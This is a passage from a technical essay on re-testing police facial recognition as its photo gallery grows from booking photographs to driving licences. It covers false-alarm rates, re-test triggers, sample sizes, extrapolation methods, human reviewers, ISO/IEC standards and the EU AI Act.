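Police add photographs every day, so they can't run a full test after every change, and most of those tests would be useless. If a gallery grows by 5% with the same mix of people, an FPIR of 1% becomes about 1.05%, a difference too small for any practical test to detect. It makes sense to reset the threshold after ordinary growth, run a full test after large growth or a new kind of entry, and monitor continuously. Adding driving licences calls for a full test because it brings both large growth and a new kind of entry.

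### A record of the population, and a trigger

A search result depends on the gallery as well as the software, so the version record should include the algorithm, the threshold, the number of people and images in the gallery, the number of people in each group, and the sources and ages of the photographs. Without this information, nobody can check later whether an old test still applies. For a document search, the record would include the number of documents from each source and in each language. For a recommender, it would include the number of items and of users in each group.

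Even small changes in how data is collected can matter. ISO/IEC gives the example of KING, a collection of speech recordings. Halfway through recording, its makers took the equipment apart and later rebuilt it from the original wiring diagram. The new recordings had a slightly different frequency response, which complicated research on the whole collection. Booking photographs probably differ from licence photographs much more than that, since different agencies take them with different cameras.

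The operator should decide what will trigger a test before the gallery grows, because afterwards there is pressure to keep a system that officers like, as when UK police leaders reversed their move to a higher threshold. The exact numbers are a matter of judgement, but these triggers would be reasonable:

- **Recalculate the threshold** when the gallery, or the number of people in any group, has grown by 25% since the last calculation.
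- **Run a full test** when either has doubled since the last full test.
- **Run a full test whatever the size** when the operator adds a new source of photographs, installs a new algorithm or starts a new kind of search, such as live cameras.
- **Review the system** when the expected number of false alarms exceeds what staff can check.

The operator should measure growth since the last test, not since the last addition, because small additions add up. Twenty additions of 4% each more than double the gallery.

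### Enlarging the gallery in steps

The force could first test the system on the 1 million booking photographs, then add licence photographs to reach 2, 4, 8 and finally 12 million. Each gallery contains all of the previous one, and the probes stay the same. The correct matches are all booking photographs, which stay in every gallery, so any decline in performance must come from the added strangers. ISO/IEC allows searches of part of a database for this purpose. It gives the example of a face recognition system tested with five galleries, from 16,000 to 691,282 entries. The system's false alarms approximately followed the formula for independent comparisons.

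The force should add the licences in random order. If it added one county at a time, a jump in errors between 4 and 8 million licences might come from the people in a particular county rather than from the number of entries. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem in their document-search test by giving each addition roughly the same mix of sources.

This part of the test can't show any benefit from growth, because none of the new entries is ever the right answer. The force needs a second set of probes, showing people whose only photograph in the full gallery comes from a licence. The system can't find any of them in the booking gallery but may find most of them in the full one. The force should report the two sets separately, because a combined figure could improve even if the system got worse at finding people who were already enrolled.

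The time between a person's two test photographs also has to be similar to the time between photographs in real use. Grother reports that a 2024 algorithm, searching a gallery of 1.6 million, missed 15.5% of females and 22.3% of males whose stored photographs were taken ten years earlier, when they were young teenagers. Many people get a first licence in their teens, so the force should break down misses by the person's age at enrolment and the age of the photograph.

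### Searches that should find nobody

A test that uses only enrolled people can't measure the FPIR, so ISO/IEC requires tests of identification systems to include people who aren't enrolled. Once the gallery includes nearly every driver, such people are hard to find, and those without a licence may be unusually young or old, or new to the state.

The solution is to pick an enrolled person with at least two photographs, take that person out of the gallery, search with one of the photographs and then put the person back. ISO/IEC calls this the jack-knife approach.

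The tester has to remove every entry for the person. Many people with a booking photograph also have a driving licence. If the tester removes only the booking photograph, the search may correctly return the licence, and the test will count this as a false match.

Relatives, however, should stay in the gallery. According to Grother, about 0.7% of Americans are identical twins. If 90% of their twins have licences, about 0.6% of non-mated searches will return the twin at any useful threshold. That is more than half of the false alarms allowed by a target FPIR of 1%. To meet that target, the force would need an FMR of about one in 3 billion for everyone else, instead of one in 1.2 billion. ISO/IEC recommends that test plans state whether comparisons between relatives count. Here, a test that excluded them would be misleading.

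In document search, testers have to recheck the questions labeled unanswerable whenever the corpus grows, because a new document may answer one of them. Declining to answer that question would then become an error.

### Resetting the threshold

The force runs 1,000 searches a month. When the gallery contains only booking photographs, it includes the right person for 300 of those searches. Adding licence photographs raises that to 800. The old threshold gave an FPIR of 1% with 1 million people. The table estimates false matches with the formula, and misses with the bell-curve scores of the ordinary model from earlier. It assumes one photograph per person and leaves out relatives.

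| Each month | 1 million people, old threshold | 12 million, old threshold | 12 million, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPIR | 1% | 11.4% | 1% |
| Searches that return the right person | 297 | 793 | 780 |
| Non-mated searches that return a stranger | 7 | 23 | 2 |
| Mated searches that return a stranger | 3 | 91 | 8 |

The expansion lets the force find almost 500 more people a month at either threshold. With the old threshold, the force finds 13 more people than with the new one, but 114 searches return a stranger instead of 10. Most forces should probably prefer the new threshold, though a force investigating only very serious crimes might not.

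The last row is easy to overlook because the FPIR covers only non-mated searches. With the old threshold, the FPIR would include 23 of the searches that return a stranger and omit the other 91. In most of those 91, the list also includes the right person, but the reviewer could still pick the wrong one. The test report should therefore count these searches separately.

Growth also changes who can be falsely matched. If the software is as likely to falsely match any one licence holder as any one person who has been arrested, 11 out of 12 false matches will now be with licence photographs. Most of the people in those photographs would be in the gallery only because they have a driving licence.

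The test has to use the same settings that officers use. Grother describes a search with Clearview AI software in which a threshold of 45 returns nobody. The investigator can then lower it to 42 and get two leads. If officers can do this, the results of a test at 45 don't apply to their searches, and the force should test at the lowest threshold it allows.

### Rates and counts for each group

Suppose the booking gallery contains 500,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, and the licences add 2 million from A and 9 million from B. A is now 5 times its original size and B is 19 times. If false matches happen only within groups, and each group started with an FPIR of 1%, the old threshold would now give an FPIR of 4.9% for A and 17.4% for B.

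If 160 of the 200 non-mated searches each month are for members of A and 40 are for members of B, A gets about eight false alarms and B about seven. The counts are nearly equal, but each search for an absent member of B is more than three times as likely to produce a false alarm. The force should report the number of false alarms as well as the false alarm rate, which shows the risk in each search.

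The total of 15 is also well below the 23 in the table, which assumed a single FMR for everyone. So forecasting even the total number of false alarms requires knowing the gallery's make-up as well as its size.

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting — Part 10* (2024) covers differences between demographic groups. Its measures include the difference and the ratio between two groups' error rates. Testers should report both when a gallery grows. If every group's false alarms rise tenfold, the ratio stays the same, so readers of a report that gave only the ratio would not see the increase.

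An average can also hide a very high rate in one group. Grother shows results for an algorithm at a threshold labelled as giving an FPIR of 0.2%. For East Asian women, about one search in 16 returned a false match with another East Asian woman.

### How large the test has to be

If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent comparisons is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So if a test finds no errors, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than 3/*n*, a result that ISO/IEC calls the Rule of 3.

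To hold the FPIR at 1% with 12 million people, the force needs an FMR of 8.4 in ten billion. To support that figure, a test would need about 3.6 billion comparisons without a false match. A large laboratory could manage this, because about 85,000 people form that many pairs.

But those pairs aren't independent, because each person appears in about 85,000 of them. One person whose face resembles many others could cause a large share of the false matches. ISO/IEC points out that *n* fully independent comparisons require 2*n* people, which here would be more than 7 billion, or most of the world's population.

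A good system can also fail a test that allows no errors. A system that exactly met the target would produce three false matches on average and have only a 5% chance of producing none. Even a system with a third of the permitted FMR would pass only about 37% of the time.

Measuring the FMR takes more data than setting an upper limit on it. With 30 errors, the tester can be 90% confident that the true rate is within 30% of the observed one, provided the comparisons are independent. At the target FMR, getting 30 errors takes about 36 billion comparisons, or all the pairs among about 267,000 people.

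The force can avoid much of this work by measuring the FPIR directly. Searching the full gallery for 300 different people who aren't in it also makes 3.6 billion comparisons. If no search returns a false match, the FPIR is probably no higher than 1%. If the FPIR is 1%, about 30 of 3,000 searches would return a false match, enough to measure the rate to within 30%. Using the same gallery for every search does little harm, because officers will search that gallery too.

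To measure each of six groups that precisely, the force would need 3,000 searches per group, or 18,000 in total. A group with an FPIR of 0.1% would need 30,000 by itself. Each search should be for a different person. ISO/IEC warns that ten searches for each of 100 people give less certainty than one for each of 1,000. The UK's test of its new police algorithm included only 60 Black women. If all the searches for the same woman tended to give the same result, a test with no false alarms would rule out only rates above about 5%.

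The force could compare its million booking photographs with one another, which would give 500 billion pairs with little effort. About 420 of them would match falsely at the target FMR, enough for a precise measurement. However, the result wouldn't apply to footage from a shop's camera, because ISO/IEC allows this method only if people are photographed in the same way, and to the same quality standard, for enrolment and for searches. Staff would also have to inspect every match before counting it as an error, because some people may be enrolled under two identities. If 1,000 people were, their correct matches would outnumber the false ones.

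### Predicting a large gallery from a small one

A force may have to choose a product before it has permission to assemble 12 million photographs. In that case, it has to extrapolate from a smaller test, which ISO/IEC permits if the tester reports the model used to extrapolate.

One approach uses the cumulative match characteristic, a curve that shows how often the right person ranks first, in the top two, in the top three and so on. In *Predicting large population data cumulative match characteristic performance from small population data*, Johnson, Sun and Bobick fit a mathematical model to this curve to predict results for a much larger population. They also worked on estimating results for larger galleries from similarity scores, in *Using similarity scores from a small gallery to estimate recognition performance* (2003).

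Any method of this kind has trouble with the most successful searches. If the right person ranks fifth among 1,000 people, four strangers scored higher, so roughly 4,000 would do so among a million. But if the right person ranks first, the share of strangers who would score higher could be zero, or it could be one in 2,000. In a gallery of a million, the right person would rank first in one case and about 500th in the other. Recommender tests that rank an item against a small random sample have the same problem. The curve also covers only enrolled people, so it can't predict the FPIR.

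Another approach uses extreme-value theory to estimate how often strangers get very high scores. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance estimation methodologies using statistical models* (2024) gives two versions. One divides the scores into blocks and fits a curve to the highest few in each, typically one to five. The other works as follows:

1. Collect scores from comparisons between different people, choose a high score *μ*, and keep only the scores above it.
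2. Fit a curve called the generalised Pareto distribution to them. It has a scale, σ, and a shape, ξ, which determines how quickly very high scores become rare.
3. Try other values of *μ*, and use one in a range where ξ stays about the same.
4. Plot the fitted curve against the real scores. If it fits well, the points lie close to a straight line, including those for the highest scores.
5. Extend the curve to the threshold needed, and report the estimated FMR with a confidence interval.

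If ζ is the share of wrong scores above *μ*, the estimated FMR at a threshold *s* is:

FMR = ζ × (1 + ξ(*s* − *μ*)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

When ξ is zero, this becomes ζ × e^(−(*s* − *μ*)/σ).

A small error in ξ can make the FMR estimate badly wrong. Suppose one wrong score in 10,000 in a test is above *μ* and the fitted ξ is zero. To reach the FMR needed for 12 million people, the force would set the threshold about 11.7σ above *μ*. If the true ξ is 0.05, the real FMR at that threshold is about one in 100 million, or 12 times the target. The FPIR would be 11.4%, the same as if the force had never raised the threshold.

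Extrapolation also fails when the small test lacks a kind of person or photograph found in the large gallery. Comparisons between relatives can create a second, smaller peak among the highest scores. ISO/IEC notes that the method still works if the sample includes relatives, and suggests separate estimates for subgroups whose scores differ significantly. But a sample of a few thousand strangers may contain no twins, and no one could tell from the fitted curve that they were missing. A curve fitted to booking photographs could also be wrong for licence photographs.

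The method estimates only the FMR, and ISO/IEC explicitly excludes the FPIR. The force would still have to convert the FMR into an FPIR by assuming that comparisons are independent, which they often aren't when the probe is blurred.

Extrapolation is therefore most useful for rejecting weak products and choosing a starting threshold. The force should still test the chosen product on the full gallery before officers rely on it. Developers of language models can't test on every future query, so they need to update their test questions as new kinds of users arrive.

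### Testing the reviewers

Grother points out that when people review the candidates, the false alarm rate of the whole system depends on both the software and the reviewer. The force therefore has to test them together.

The force could run the same probes against the old and new galleries and give the candidate lists to its usual reviewers, without telling them which gallery each list came from. Many of the lists should contain no right answer, as in real work. The force would need about 200 lists from each gallery to detect a rise in wrong picks from 10% to 20%, and more if the same few reviewers judged them all.

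A modest drop in reviewers' accuracy can turn more innocent people into leads for investigators. With the old threshold, 23 non-mated searches a month return a stranger. If reviewers reject all the candidates in 70% of these searches, about seven innocent people a month become leads. If closer look-alikes reduce that rate to 50%, the number rises to 11 or 12.

After the launch, the force could keep measuring both the software and the reviewers by slipping searches with known answers among the real ones. This would solve the main problem with monitoring by revealing misses as well as false matches. The force would have to remove the test searches from the case records so that no investigator acted on one.

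In document search, the human step is the user reading the answer. Testers could check whether users notice when an answer relies on an outdated policy, and repeat the check as old versions of policies accumulate.

### What standards and law require

ISO/IEC's Part 1 already requires much of this procedure. Testers must report the number of enrolled references, the demographics of the people tested, the thresholds used, and the FPIR and FNIR. They must also estimate the uncertainty in their results, but reporting it is optional. Part 1 discourages summarizing results with the equal error rate, which is sensible because that rate hides the effect of gallery size.

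The clauses on identification contain no rule about how much a gallery can grow before a test is out of date. A vendor could follow them carefully in a test with 1 million people, and a police force could still quote the result after its gallery reached 12 million. The report would include the size of the test gallery, but someone would have to notice that it no longer matched the size of the police gallery.

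Part 10 has clauses on one-to-many searches, choosing thresholds, sample sizes and reporting how the operator manages thresholds, but none of its clause headings concerns a growing database. ISO/IEC marked it for revision in 2025, months after publishing it. The committee could use the revision to add a trigger for re-testing.

In the European Union, the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment if a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". Broadly, this is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. The definition sets no threshold for database growth. A provider that had planned for 12 million entries would have a good argument that reaching that number wasn't a substantial modification. The argument would be much weaker if the original assessment covered only people who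 had been arrested and the police then added every driver.

National police rules and procurement policies may also require re-testing, so a force has to check those that apply to it. It can also write the triggers for re-testing into its contract with the vendor. If the contract's accuracy guarantee specifies the gallery's size, its mix of groups and the quality of the probes, it will be clear when the guarantee no longer applies. The contract could also state who pays for the next test.
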